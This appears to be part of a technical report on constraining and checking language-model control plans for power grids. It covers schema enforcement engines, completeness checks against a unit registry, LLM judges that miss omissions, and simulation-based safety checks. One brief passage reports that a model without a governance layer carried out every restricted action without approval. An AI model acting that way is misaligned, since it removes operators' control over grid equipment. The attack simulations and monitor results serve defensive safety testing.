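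The second keyword, `contains`, can require at least one entry that names G4. Six such rules and a maximum of six entries would rule out every omission. A validator can apply these rules to a finished plan, but Geng and colleagues found that none of the six engines they examined supported `contains` or `uniqueItems` in late 2024. Engine developers had little reason to add these keywords, since only 23 of about 10,000 real schemas used `contains` and 117 used `uniqueItems`.

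A designer who needs a list can instead use the keyword `prefixItems` to fix the name at each position, with G1 first, G2 second and so on. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* includes `prefixItems` among the features added for Gemini models. The schema must still set a minimum length, because `prefixItems` alone accepts a list that ends early.

### Room to decline

Requiring a number for every generator can lead the model to invent one. Suppose G4's sensor has failed and the prompt contains no reading for it. A model that might otherwise have left G4 out or asked for the reading can now finish only by writing a number, even if it has no basis for one. OpenAI warns that its models will always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input doesn't fit. A simple check of the names in the plan would catch a missing generator but not a plausible, invented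 setpoint.

The schema therefore needs values that mean something other than a new setpoint:

```json
"G4": {"anyOf": [{"type": "number"},
                 {"enum": ["hold", "no_decision"]}]}
```

"hold" and "no_decision" should stay separate. "hold" is a command, which G4's controller can carry out by keeping the unit at 80 MW. "no_decision" means the model had no good basis for a command, so the unit needs an operator or a fallback. If one word covered both cases, a missing sensor reading would look like a deliberate choice to hold.

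Models may use these values too rarely or too often. The weakest model in Li's restaurant test often accepted orders that it should have refused or queried, so an option to decline is not enough. Conversely, a model could hold all six generators while demand rises, and the plan would still fit the schema. Software can at least count the holds and raise an alarm when there are unusually many.

### What engines accept and what they enforce

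An engine may accept a schema and then enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and define three kinds of coverage:

- *Declared coverage* is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error.
- *Empirical coverage* is the share for which the experiment's output matched the schema.
- *True coverage* is the share for which the engine allows exactly the outputs that the schema allows. Nobody can measure this by testing alone, because a schema can have infinitely many valid outputs.

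The *compliance rate* is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it measures how far a designer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema. The table compares simple schemas for function calls with schemas of 100 to 500 fields from public code on GitHub.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: output valid | 100–500 fields: accepted | 100–500 fields: output valid |
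| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (schema in the prompt) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The results in the first five rows come from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so OpenAI's row isn't directly comparable to them. Google's engine supported less than 1% of the larger schemas.

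OpenAI's engine rejected 91% of the large schemas, but whenever it accepted one, the output was valid. XGrammar accepted 69%, and fewer than half of those led to valid output. For a control system, rejecting a schema is a much better failure than ignoring one of its rules, because the designer learns on the first attempt that the engine can't enforce the schema. An engine that ignores a rule may produce complete plans for months before it produces one that leaves out a generator.

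Geng and colleagues also tested the engines directly by feeding each one JSON texts known to be valid or invalid, one token at a time, and recording whether the mask would have blocked them. XGrammar let through invalid texts in 38 of 43 categories of schema rules, and Guidance in only one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, and XGrammar in three. Anyone who runs an open engine can repeat this test on their own schema with a plan that lacks G4.

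Outlines did badly mainly because it timed out. The tests stopped after 40 seconds, and Outlines often needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes for schemas with `minItems`, `maxItems` or `enum`. The list schema for the six generators uses all three.

These versions of the engines are two years old, so the percentages are probably too low for current ones. For example, OpenAI's engine now supports `minItems`, which it did not then.

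### Limits on size

A form with one field per generator also has to fit within the provider's limits. The current guides give these:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fields in a schema | 5,000 | No fixed number, but a limit on the compiled grammar |
| Optional fields | None, all must be required | 24 |
| Fields with alternative types, such as a number or a word | No stated limit | 16 |
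| Allowed values in all `enum` lists together | 1,000 | No stated limit |
| Minimum length of a list | Any | 0 or 1 |
| Minimum and maximum of a number | Enforced | Not enforced during generation |

Under OpenAI's limits, a form with one number per generator could cover 5,000 generators. If the form also lists "hold" and "no_decision" as options for each generator, it reaches the limit of 1,000 `enum` values at 500 generators. Replacing both words with a single empty value (`null`) avoids this limit, but then `null` could mean either one.

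Anthropic's limit on alternative types allows at most 16 generators to accept either a number or a word. A designer can get around this by giving each generator two required fields: an action ("set", "hold" or "no_decision") and a number, which software ignores unless the action is "set". The list schema won't work here, because Anthropic can't require a list to have six entries. It also can't keep a setpoint between 0 and 120 MW while the model writes. Its programming tools move such limits into the field's description, and some of them check the finished output against the original schema.

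Anthropic's compiled grammars can also delay a plan when the registry changes. Anthropic stores each grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but a new schema has to compile first, and the request fails if that takes more than 180 seconds. If software writes the schema from the registry, losing a generator changes the schema, and the first plan after the loss has to wait for the new schema to compile. Compiling a schema for each likely outage in advance would help avoid this delay.

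A smaller exception is that Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of `enum` values. The letter that may change is typically the one after a space. The names G1 to G6 are probably safe, but a plant with both a "Pump a" and a "Pump A" should rename one of them.

Google's limits are harder to establish. *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on its developer forum, quotes a warning that the service "may reject very large or deeply nested schemas" and complains that designers must find the limit by trial and error. In another post, *500 INTERNAL error when using structured output with large "maxItems"*, Joe1 reported that requiring at least 100 list entries made every request fail. A reply suggested trying 50 or 75. Google may have fixed this since.

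Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, found such limits with realistic schemas. They asked each of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to fill in forms from 35 PDFs, once with the schema in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. Enforcement lowered the number of valid outputs from 107 of 210 to 77.

One schema, the form for CVs, accounts for most of this drop. It has only 31 fields, and the models filled it in validly in 26 of 42 attempts from the prompt alone. All three providers refused to enforce it, so the count with enforcement was zero. Without the CV schema, the totals are nearly the same, at 81 of 168 from the prompt alone and 77 of 168 with enforcement.

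The largest form, for company financial reports, has 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, none of the 42 attempts was valid. Of these, 20 had a stray comma before a closing bracket and 19 were empty. Enforcing the schema should prevent the stray commas, but it produced no valid forms either.

A plan for 369 generators may still succeed. The financial form needed about 24,400 tokens per report, while a flat form with one short number per generator might need 4,000. Length seems to matter as well as the number of fields. A form for research papers had only 16 fields, but its long citation lists required even more text than the financial reports, and only 39% of the attempts from the prompt alone were valid. The models are also about a year old, so newer ones may do better. Still, a designer should test the full registry with the chosen provider before relying on its enforcement, since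 a provider that accepts a schema for six generators may reject one for 60.

### Fewer gaps, more wrong values

Required fields also prevent omissions in practice. In tests by Tenckhoff and colleagues on office emails, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model often left out keys. With the schema enforced, neither that model nor the five larger ones left out any.

With enforcement, the total number of wrong values and surplus fields across all models rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of this rise could be an artefact, because values can be counted only in outputs that parse, and enforcement made almost all outputs parse.

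The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 allows a cleaner comparison because only one of its 995 outputs was unusable without enforcement. Enforcing the schema reduced its fully correct outputs from 433 to 364, so dozens of emails it had handled correctly now had at least one wrong value. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a schema that applies from the first token may have prevented this. This is a guess that Tenckhoff and colleagues don't test.

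Enforcing a schema also works better when the prompt includes it. With the schema enforced, the models produced 6,129 fully correct outputs when the prompt omitted it and 7,646 when the prompt included both the schema and an example. A mask can force the model to write a number after "G4", but it doesn't indicate whether the number should be in megawatts or kilowatts. Anthropic automatically adds an explanation of the format to the prompt.

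### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether such losses are inevitable. According to Geng and colleagues, Tam and colleagues reported that models did worse under format restrictions, and Kurt replied that poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas had caused the decline.

A format could plausibly do harm in two ways. The simpler is that it leaves no room for intermediate calculations. If the schema starts with the setpoint for G1, a model that doesn't reason beforehand has to output that number before it has added anything up.

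The mask also distorts the model's probabilities. It checks one token at a time, so the model can begin an invalid name and then be forced to change it to a valid one. Suppose the list schema is in force and the model would most likely name G1B, a generator that the operators scrapped years ago. After `"G`, the model gives 60% to `1` and 40% to `4`. The mask allows `1` because G1 exists. The model then gives 90% to `B`, which the mask blocks, and 10% to the closing quotation mark, which is now the only choice. As a result, the plan names G1 60% of the time and G4 40% of the time.

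If software had instead let the model write freely and discarded every invalid name, it would have kept G1 6% of the time and G4 40% of the time, so G4 would have made up 87% of the valid names.

In general, let p(x) be the model's own probability of writing a valid plan x, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. Throwing away invalid plans gives each valid plan the probability p(x) / P(valid), which leaves their relative odds unchanged. Constrained decoding gives

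q(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ)

The product varies between plans and is smallest for those the mask had to change most. Those plans get the largest boost, even though they are furthest from what the model would have written without the mask.

The mask can distort numbers in the same way. In a hypothetical case from Geng and colleagues, a model would have written "89,000", but the mask blocks the comma and the model writes 890000 instead. On a grid that takes setpoints in kilowatts, this would command ten times the intended output. The form with fixed fields prevents this distortion in names but not in numbers.

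Geng and colleagues ran their own test on three of the disputed tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B and four engines. The output was a JSON object with a reasoning field followed by an answer field.

| Task | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint, lowest to highest engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joining the last letters of several names | 50.7% | 51.2–54.0% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 52.6% | 52.6–55.9% |
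| School maths problems | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |

No engine made the model worse, and Guidance did best on all three tasks. The benchmark's code is published under Guidance's name, so its developers had an interest in this result. The test also favoured constraints, because the schema let the model reason before answering. The result is good evidence that a fixed format does no harm by itself, but it provides little evidence about schemas that require the answer straight away.

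The 2026 results are mixed. Li found no clear difference for the strongest model in the restaurant test. In Ferguson and colleagues' ExtractBench, enforcement raised GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers from 6.2% to 51.0%, but lowered GPT-5's share on credit agreements from 86.9% to 70.0%. The gain is large because the benchmark counts every field of an invalid output as wrong. The drop comes from only ten documents, so two failed outputs could produce it.

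Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may take some of the model's attention away from the document. This seems unlikely as stated, because separate software computes the mask that blocks tokens the grammar forbids. Any loss in plan quality would be easier to explain by a change in which tokens are chosen, or by the model having less room to reason.

The evidence supports Kurt's side better than it supports a general rule that formats harm reasoning, although DeepSeek-R1's lost answers show that enforcing a format can do harm. A planner should let the model reason first and apply the schema only to the plan. With Anthropic's models, the designer should use the model's separate thinking for that reasoning, because a schema field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. None of these tests required a model to balance commands to many units against a shared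 total, a task in which reasoning probably matters more than in reading an email.

### Grammar-constrained robot commands

*Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang, 2026) applies a grammar to something closer to a control plan. The system turns spoken-style requests into a list of robot actions such as "Taking" or "Bringing". Each action can have only certain elements, such as the object to carry and its destination.

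Despite the title, a Llama 3 8B model with extra training on 590 examples first writes its answer without grammar constraints. Software then replaces synonyms with standard names, may discard elements that the action doesn't allow, and checks the result against the grammar. If the check fails, the system asks the model to try again.

The researchers tested four versions on 66 requests and counted how often the output matched the reference exactly:

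| Version | Exact match | No usable command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model without extra training | 0% | 97% |
| Grammar alone | 21.2% | 28.8% |
| Model with extra training | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Trained model with grammar | 48.5% | 24.2% |

Adding the grammar to the trained model raised the number of exact matches from 24 to 32, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Failures fell only from 17 to 16. Without the grammar, the trained model often failed because it replied conversationally instead of in JSON. A mask during generation would have prevented those replies, though nobody knows how many of the resulting JSON answers would have been correct.

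When the combined system fails, it returns `"frames": []`, an empty list of actions. Huo and colleagues state that their process guarantees valid commands, and an empty list does satisfy the format. But the robot would have received no command for almost a quarter of the requests.

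## Finding what is missing from a finished plan

An empty list of actions can satisfy a grammar, but comparing it with the registry shows that units are missing. This comparison takes a few lines of code and doesn't need a language model. Without a trusted registry, someone or something has to notice what is missing, and language models are bad at this.

### The completeness check

The check begins before the model writes anything and ends just before software releases the plan:

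1. Before building the prompt, copy the registry and record its version number and the time. Call the set of units in this copy U.
2. When the model has finished, confirm that it stopped normally. Parse the plan with a strict parser that rejects any object containing the same name twice.
3. Expand shorthand, such as HIVE's unit ranges, and convert every identifier to a standard form.
4. Let A be the set of all identifiers in the plan, and V the set of those that have a usable command.
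5. Compute U − V, the units without a usable command, and A − U, the invented identifiers.
6. Count the entries for each identifier and list any identifier that has more than one.
7. Just before release, read the registry's version number again.

The plan passes if steps 5 and 6 find nothing and the version number is the same.

In the faulty six-generator plan, all six entries are well formed, so A and V are both {G1, G2, G3, G5, G6, G7}. Step 5 returns {G4} and {G7}, step 6 returns nothing, and the plan fails. The running time grows in proportion to the number of units and entries, so checking a plan for 1,000 units takes a few milliseconds at most.

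Step 4 needs two sets so that a unit whose entry reads "ninety" or "no_decision" still counts as missing.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Changing "g2" to "G2" is harmless on this grid, but in a plant with both a "Pump a" and a "Pump A", the same rule would merge two units, and a command for one would count for both. A designer can test the rule by applying it to the registry and checking that the number of distinct names stays the same. Software should not replace an unknown name with the most similar real one. G7 differs by one character from the names of all six generators, so any replacement would be a guess.

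Step 7 matters even when a change makes the plan look better. If operators disconnect G4 while the model is writing, omitting G4 becomes correct, but the other five generators must each produce 108 MW to meet demand, and the plan assigns them only 90 MW each. The registry can also change after step 7, while the commands are in transit. Sending the version number with the plan mostly solves this problem, if the receiving system rejects plans with an old number.

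The check covers only names, so a plan with swapped setpoints still passes.

### When the registry is wrong

The check compares the plan only with the registry, so it overlooks any existing unit that is in neither. If R is the set of units that exist, the units without a command are R − V, but the check computes U − V. Suppose a crew connects a new generator, G8, and nobody registers it for three days. With a plan every five minutes, 864 plans pass the check without a command for G8.

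Other safeguards that use the same registry fail along with the check. Software builds the prompt from the registry, so the prompt omits G8, and a schema built from the registry would reject its name. If the registry instead includes a scrapped generator, the model assigns it 90 MW, the plan passes the check, and the grid ends up 90 MW short.

Reference lists can have many gaps even when experts wrote them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Researchers commonly use these notes as the correct answers when testing AI systems. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 such discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts.

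Doctors leave out some details on purpose, and an equipment registry is much simpler than a consultation, so these rates are weak evidence of how often registries are wrong. But one case shows how the check can fail when its list is incomplete. Fox and colleagues wrote a new list of facts for each consultation and corrected the notes until they included everything on it. One corrected note still didn't mention that the patient was 74, although the transcript did, apparently because the age wasn't on the list.

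Finding a gap in the registry requires evidence from outside it. Software can look for devices that send measurements but have no entry. It can also compare totals. If the registered generators report 480 MW and grid meters show 505 MW, something unregistered is probably producing the other 25 MW. This comparison could miss a small unit whose output is within the measurement error.

Two independent lists can also be used to estimate how many units both have missed. Suppose a maintenance list contains 190 units, and a network scan finds 180 units, including 171 of the 190 on the list, or 90%. If the scan found 90% of all units, there are 200 in total. The two lists together contain 199, so about one unit is on neither. This estimate is probably too low, because a unit that nobody installed properly is likely to be absent from both lists.

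### Asking a second model

Some plans have no registry. For example, an operator might tell a model to close every valve that feeds a leaking tank when the model has only a written description of the plant. The designer could then ask a second model, usually called a judge, whether the plan leaves anything out.

Chen and colleagues, who compared listing with judging on the 15-word lists, also describe a logical limit on this kind of review. A reviewer who always knows whether a named valve belongs in the plan needs only one question to expose a valve that was wrongly included. But if the plan closes valves 11, 12 and 13, questions about those three get the same answers whether or not valve 14 also feeds the tank. The reviewer can't rule out an omission without thinking to ask about valve 14.

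Determining whether a finished plan is missing anything requires outside knowledge of how many items there should be, or which ones. Chen and colleagues call this knowledge a coverage certificate. If a plan lists three valves, knowing that there should be four would show that one is missing, but identifying it would take a registry of the valves by name.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests an easier version of the task, in which the model can see the complete original. Each of its 4,302 tasks gives the model a poem, a number sequence or a proposed code change from GitHub, along with a copy missing about 10% of the lines, and asks for the missing lines. The tasks average about 5,000 tokens. The table shows F1 for some of the 14 models tested.

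| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Models found added lines much more easily than removed ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored around 99%. The same models had scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on removed lines. Part of the difference must come from the choice of text, since a sentence about wizards stands out in an old poem, but the gap seems too large for this to explain all of it.

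The proposed explanation is that the model's attention mechanism cannot attend to a deleted line. Each token in the input has a *key*, a list of numbers that the model uses at later steps to find relevant tokens, and a deleted line has no keys. To test this, the researchers put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had removed something. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

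This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the markers also show the model how many lines are missing and where, which would help under almost any theory. Even with markers, all three models made many mistakes, so keys can't be the full explanation.

Models were worse at finding missing lines when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because neighbouring missing lines can be copied out as one uninterrupted stretch. A control plan that omits one generator among hundreds is therefore among the harder cases.

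The newest of these models came out in the first half of 2025, and current ones would very likely score higher, especially with reasoning. But Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve all of these tasks in time proportional to the length of the text. The number sequences are the closest to a list of unit numbers, and even the best model made mistakes on them that a few lines of code would avoid.

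### Missing words in answer sets

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested reviewers on answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. Each key in this test listed the words that share a given meaning. The researchers left some keys correct, added two wrong words to others, and removed two right words from the rest. The reviewer could propose removing or adding words. The researchers' main experiments used models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8.

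| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Needless additions per correct key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model found more of the missing words mostly because it added far more words of every kind. Some of the additions counted as needless may have been real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks.

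A second test removed that doubt. GPT-5.1 received one of the 15-word lists, its rule, and a key meant to list every word that satisfied the rule. It caught 94.3% of the wrong words and 63.6% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removing words from 64.0% of the correct keys and adding words to 54.4% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words, and the 9 could be due to chance. The subtraction is only a rough correction, because any needless addition counts as a false alarm, while a detection counts only if the model adds the word that was missing.

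GPT-5.1 was given every candidate word, much as a judge would be given every unit if a designer pasted the registry into its prompt. It also had to apply a rule to each word. A plan that covers every unit doesn't require that step, so GPT-5.1 would probably do better on a plan. Even so, giving the registry to a model is a poor substitute for comparing the two lists in code.

Repeated review can also increase the number of missing entries. Each round removes some wrong entries but leaves the existing omissions in place. In a control plan, removing a wrong command for G4 leaves G4 without any command.

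### Judges of clinical notes

The most detailed evidence on judges and omissions comes from medicine. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in such notes. The usual automatic check is a judge that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues' study, from August 2026, measures whether judges can detect omissions that the researchers know are there.

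They started with 112 corrected notes and made 495 flawed copies, each with one error. In 293 copies they removed a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered one. They then tested eight versions of a judge, all based on the same GPT model with reasoning off. The versions differed in three ways:

- *What to check:* whether the transcript supports everything in the note, or also whether anything important is missing.
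- *How to answer:* yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10.
- *How often to ask:* once, or eight times with the answers combined.

The researchers first measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the correct note, counting a tie as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In real use, a judge is given only one note, with no correct copy to compare it to. No version of the judge was usable this way. The versions that looked for missing facts and answered yes or no flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the correct notes.

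Better instructions barely helped. Deleting the line "Omissions are NOT errors" from the prompt of one judge, which Fox's company runs commercially, made no real difference. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge flagged 12.1% of correct notes with or without this instruction. A program that automatically rewrote prompts and kept the best ones produced no reliable gain when the judge ran without reasoning.

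Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first uses a series of separate model calls. One call lists the facts from the transcript alone, another removes weak facts and grades the rest by importance, and further calls check whether each remaining fact is in the note. Software then flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second uses a single prompt, written by the automatic rewriting program, to have the model do the listing and checking itself. The single prompt worked only when the model's reasoning was turned on.

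| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged | Cost per note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best scoring judge, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | not compared here |
| Separate calls to list and check facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The separate calls and the single prompt both miss most omissions. When the separate calls flag an omission, they identify the missing fact, whereas the single prompt returns only a score below 10. The separate calls cost about ten times as much.

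About a third of the improvement comes from giving the judge the list of facts, and the rest comes from asking for a separate verdict on each one. In a further experiment, an ordinary judge's result on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634 when the researchers gave it the list but still asked for one overall score. It rose to 0.786 when they asked for a separate verdict on each fact.

Averaging those verdicts loses much of the gain, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. With the threshold set to flag 2.1% of correct notes, averaging caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

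Both methods missed nearly all the omissions where the researchers removed a fact from its proper place in a note but left a second mention elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the separate calls flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor who read the whole note might still find the fact, so some of these omissions matter less.

The rates also changed on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The separate calls flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which earlier reviewers had found no fault. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes lack more facts than the test notes did, and some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct.

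The basic result seems fairly solid. A Gemini model showed the same gap on two of the eight versions, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. Reasoning raised an ordinary judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, but it also improved detection of added content. The main weakness is that the researchers used their own procedure to decide which facts a note should contain, and no independent clinician has confirmed that leaving them out would be an error.

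### From clinical notes to control plans

A registry removes most of the difficulty of the clinical task, because it lists the units that belong in the plan and software can check whether "G4" appears without interpreting prose. The detection rates of 24.6% and 36.9% therefore don't apply to a plan with a registry. Comparing the plan with the registry finds every registered unit that lacks a usable command.

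The results suggest that the comparison should list the missing units instead of giving a percentage, since a plan that covers 999 of 1,000 units is 99.9% complete but still leaves one without a command. The comparison should also ignore comments, because a model might write "G4 will support the increase" in a comment and then give G4 no command. The notes that mentioned a fact in the wrong place had a similar problem.

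The enumerating methods also had a weakness with added or altered content. The separate calls scored only 0.66 on it when the researchers averaged the verdicts, because an invented fact doesn't make any listed fact disappear. The completeness check avoids this weakness by computing A − U as well as U − V.

Checking a plan against a registry of units doesn't catch every omission. A plan that starts a pump but never stops it can pass, because the pump's name still appears. If designers know which commands must occur together, such as start and stop, they can list each required command with its unit and run the same check on that list.

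If there is no registry of valves, the best approach is probably to create one first. A model can list the valves in the plant description without seeing the plan, so a gap in the plan can't influence the list. A person then corrects the list, and ordinary code compares it with the plan. The remaining risk is that the list is incomplete.

Estimates of this risk vary widely. Fox and colleagues' extraction method recovered 646 of the 650 facts (99.4%) that people had written down for the same consultations, after models had screened out some poor lists. If errors were independent, about 91% of lists for 16 units would be complete at that rate. But in Chen and Fleming's patent experiment, a single query found 65.6% of the control components.

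Using a judge alone would be much worse. In the earlier example, a planner writes 288 plans a day for 16 units, and about 4.6 of those plans are incomplete. If the single prompt performed as it did on the test notes, it would catch about 1.7 of the incomplete plans and raise nearly 18 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real, so an operator would have good reason to start ignoring them.

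### Whether people notice

People also miss omissions, but they may not miss them more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. If this holds elsewhere, the tendency to catch added content more often than missing content is a weakness of model judges more than of review in general.

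The physicians didn't have the source documents. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who did have the source found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%, but a reader could notice those omissions from the text alone. These tasks are too different to compare directly, though the figures suggest that a reviewer should have the list of units beside the plan.

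*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. It also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so people can improve a draft overall. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. An operator who took that long over a plan would have half a minute left before the next one arrived.

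People may also check less carefully when a system is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. The detection rates above don't measure this effect separately. A planner could well encourage it, because in the 16-unit example an operator would see about 62 complete plans for every incomplete one. On COA-GPT's map, the only sign of a missing unit is a missing arrow, which an operator who has become less careful could overlook.

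If a registry of units exists, software can check the plan against it for completeness before displaying the plan, and add a line that reads "G4: no command". This gives the operator something visible to react to, as the markers in *AbsenceBench* did for the models.

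## Testing whether valid commands are safe to carry out

A plan can give a unit for every quantity, contain only valid commands and still cause damage. Suppose three identical power lines, each rated at 80 MW, join towns A, B and C in a triangle, and 90 MW flows from A to C. The direct line carries 60 MW and the other 30 MW goes through B. The command `open_line(A-C)` fits the schema and names a real line, but it would send all 90 MW through B and overload both remaining lines.

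A consequence check catches such commands by trying them in a simulation first:

1. Software takes a snapshot of the current state, such as each generator's output, the demand at each point and the lines in service.
2. It applies the proposed command to a simulation that starts from this snapshot.
3. It compares the predicted state with the limits, such as the line ratings.
4. It releases the command only if the predicted state is within every limit.

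### TwinGridShield's release rule

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a check of this kind for power grids. It accepts commands to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers (load shedding) or do nothing. Let x be the current state, a the proposed command, f̂(x, a) the state that the simulation predicts, and S the set of states within all limits. The release rule is

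G(x, a) = 1[a fits the schema] × 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false, and software releases the command only if G is 1. A state belongs to S if it meets four conditions:

- The grid is still in one piece and the equations have a solution.
- No line carries more than its rating.
- Every generator is within its limits.
- Load shedding stays within a total budget and a separate budget for critical customers.

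The simulation is a *DC power flow*, a simplified calculation in which the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. Let θ be the list of angles, A a matrix that records which points each line joins, and B a matrix of how easily each line carries power. Then the power entering the grid at each point is p = AᵀBAθ, and the flows on the lines are f = BAθ. Software gets p from generation and demand, solves the first equation for θ, and uses θ in the second to calculate the flows. On Rafy's small test grid, the whole check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds.

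Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside S, given three assumptions:

1. Every command to the equipment goes through the check.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
3. The simulation exactly predicts every quantity that S limits.

The proof is short. The rule releases a command only if the predicted state is in S, and under the third assumption the predicted state is the real one. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on the assumptions.

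A designer can largely prevent a language model from carrying out restricted actions without approval by giving it no direct access to the equipment. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested a decision-support system for grid control rooms in which a software layer enforces four safety rules. The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, and enforcing them took 12 to 16 milliseconds. Without the layer, the same model carried out every restricted action without approval.

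### The 14-bus experiment

Rafy tested the check on a standard model grid with 14 buses (points where lines, generators and customers connect), five generators and 20 lines. The standard model has no binding line ratings, so Rafy set each one to 1.35 times the line's normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. Each trial used randomly varied demand and one proposed command.

Rafy used a random source, not a language model, to propose commands. In 500 trials simulating an attack, Rafy set the source to pick an unsafe command 84% of the time, and it produced 421 unsafe commands. This result therefore does not measure how often a language model would propose an unsafe command.

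Schema validation stopped none of the 421 unsafe commands from the attack trials, because the source produced only well-formed commands. A filter that looked for suspicious text in the prompt let 210 through. The consequence check stopped all 421. In another 500 trials without an attack, it also blocked every unsafe command and released every safe one. Of the 461 commands it rejected in total, 330 would have overloaded a line and 66 would have split the grid.

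Rafy used the same simulation to label commands as unsafe and to decide whether to release them, so this perfect score shows only that the software follows its own rule, as Rafy says. A second experiment is more informative because the real grid differed from the simulated one. The table shows the share of truly unsafe commands that the check released in that experiment.

| Size of the error | Demand at each point wrong by up to this much | True line ratings lower by this much |
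| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand do less harm than errors in the ratings because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The errors in the ratings are all in the same direction. If every true rating is 20% below the modelled one, the check accepts overloads between 80% and 100% of the modelled rating. Testing against 80% of the modelled ratings would have rejected exactly these overloads, but it would block some safe commands on a grid whose ratings are correct.

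### When the planner and the check share an error

A check is of little help if it relies on the same wrong data as the planner. Xia (2026) measured this in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, using a simulated local grid with 26 solar units. Each request was to let some of the units export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The voltage had to stay within 5% of its nominal value. With correct data, a check using a full voltage simulation approved 3% of the unsafe requests. When the records listed one unit on the wrong phase, meaning the wrong one of the supply's three conductors, the check approved 42%. When an attacker falsified the units' readings, it approved 95%.

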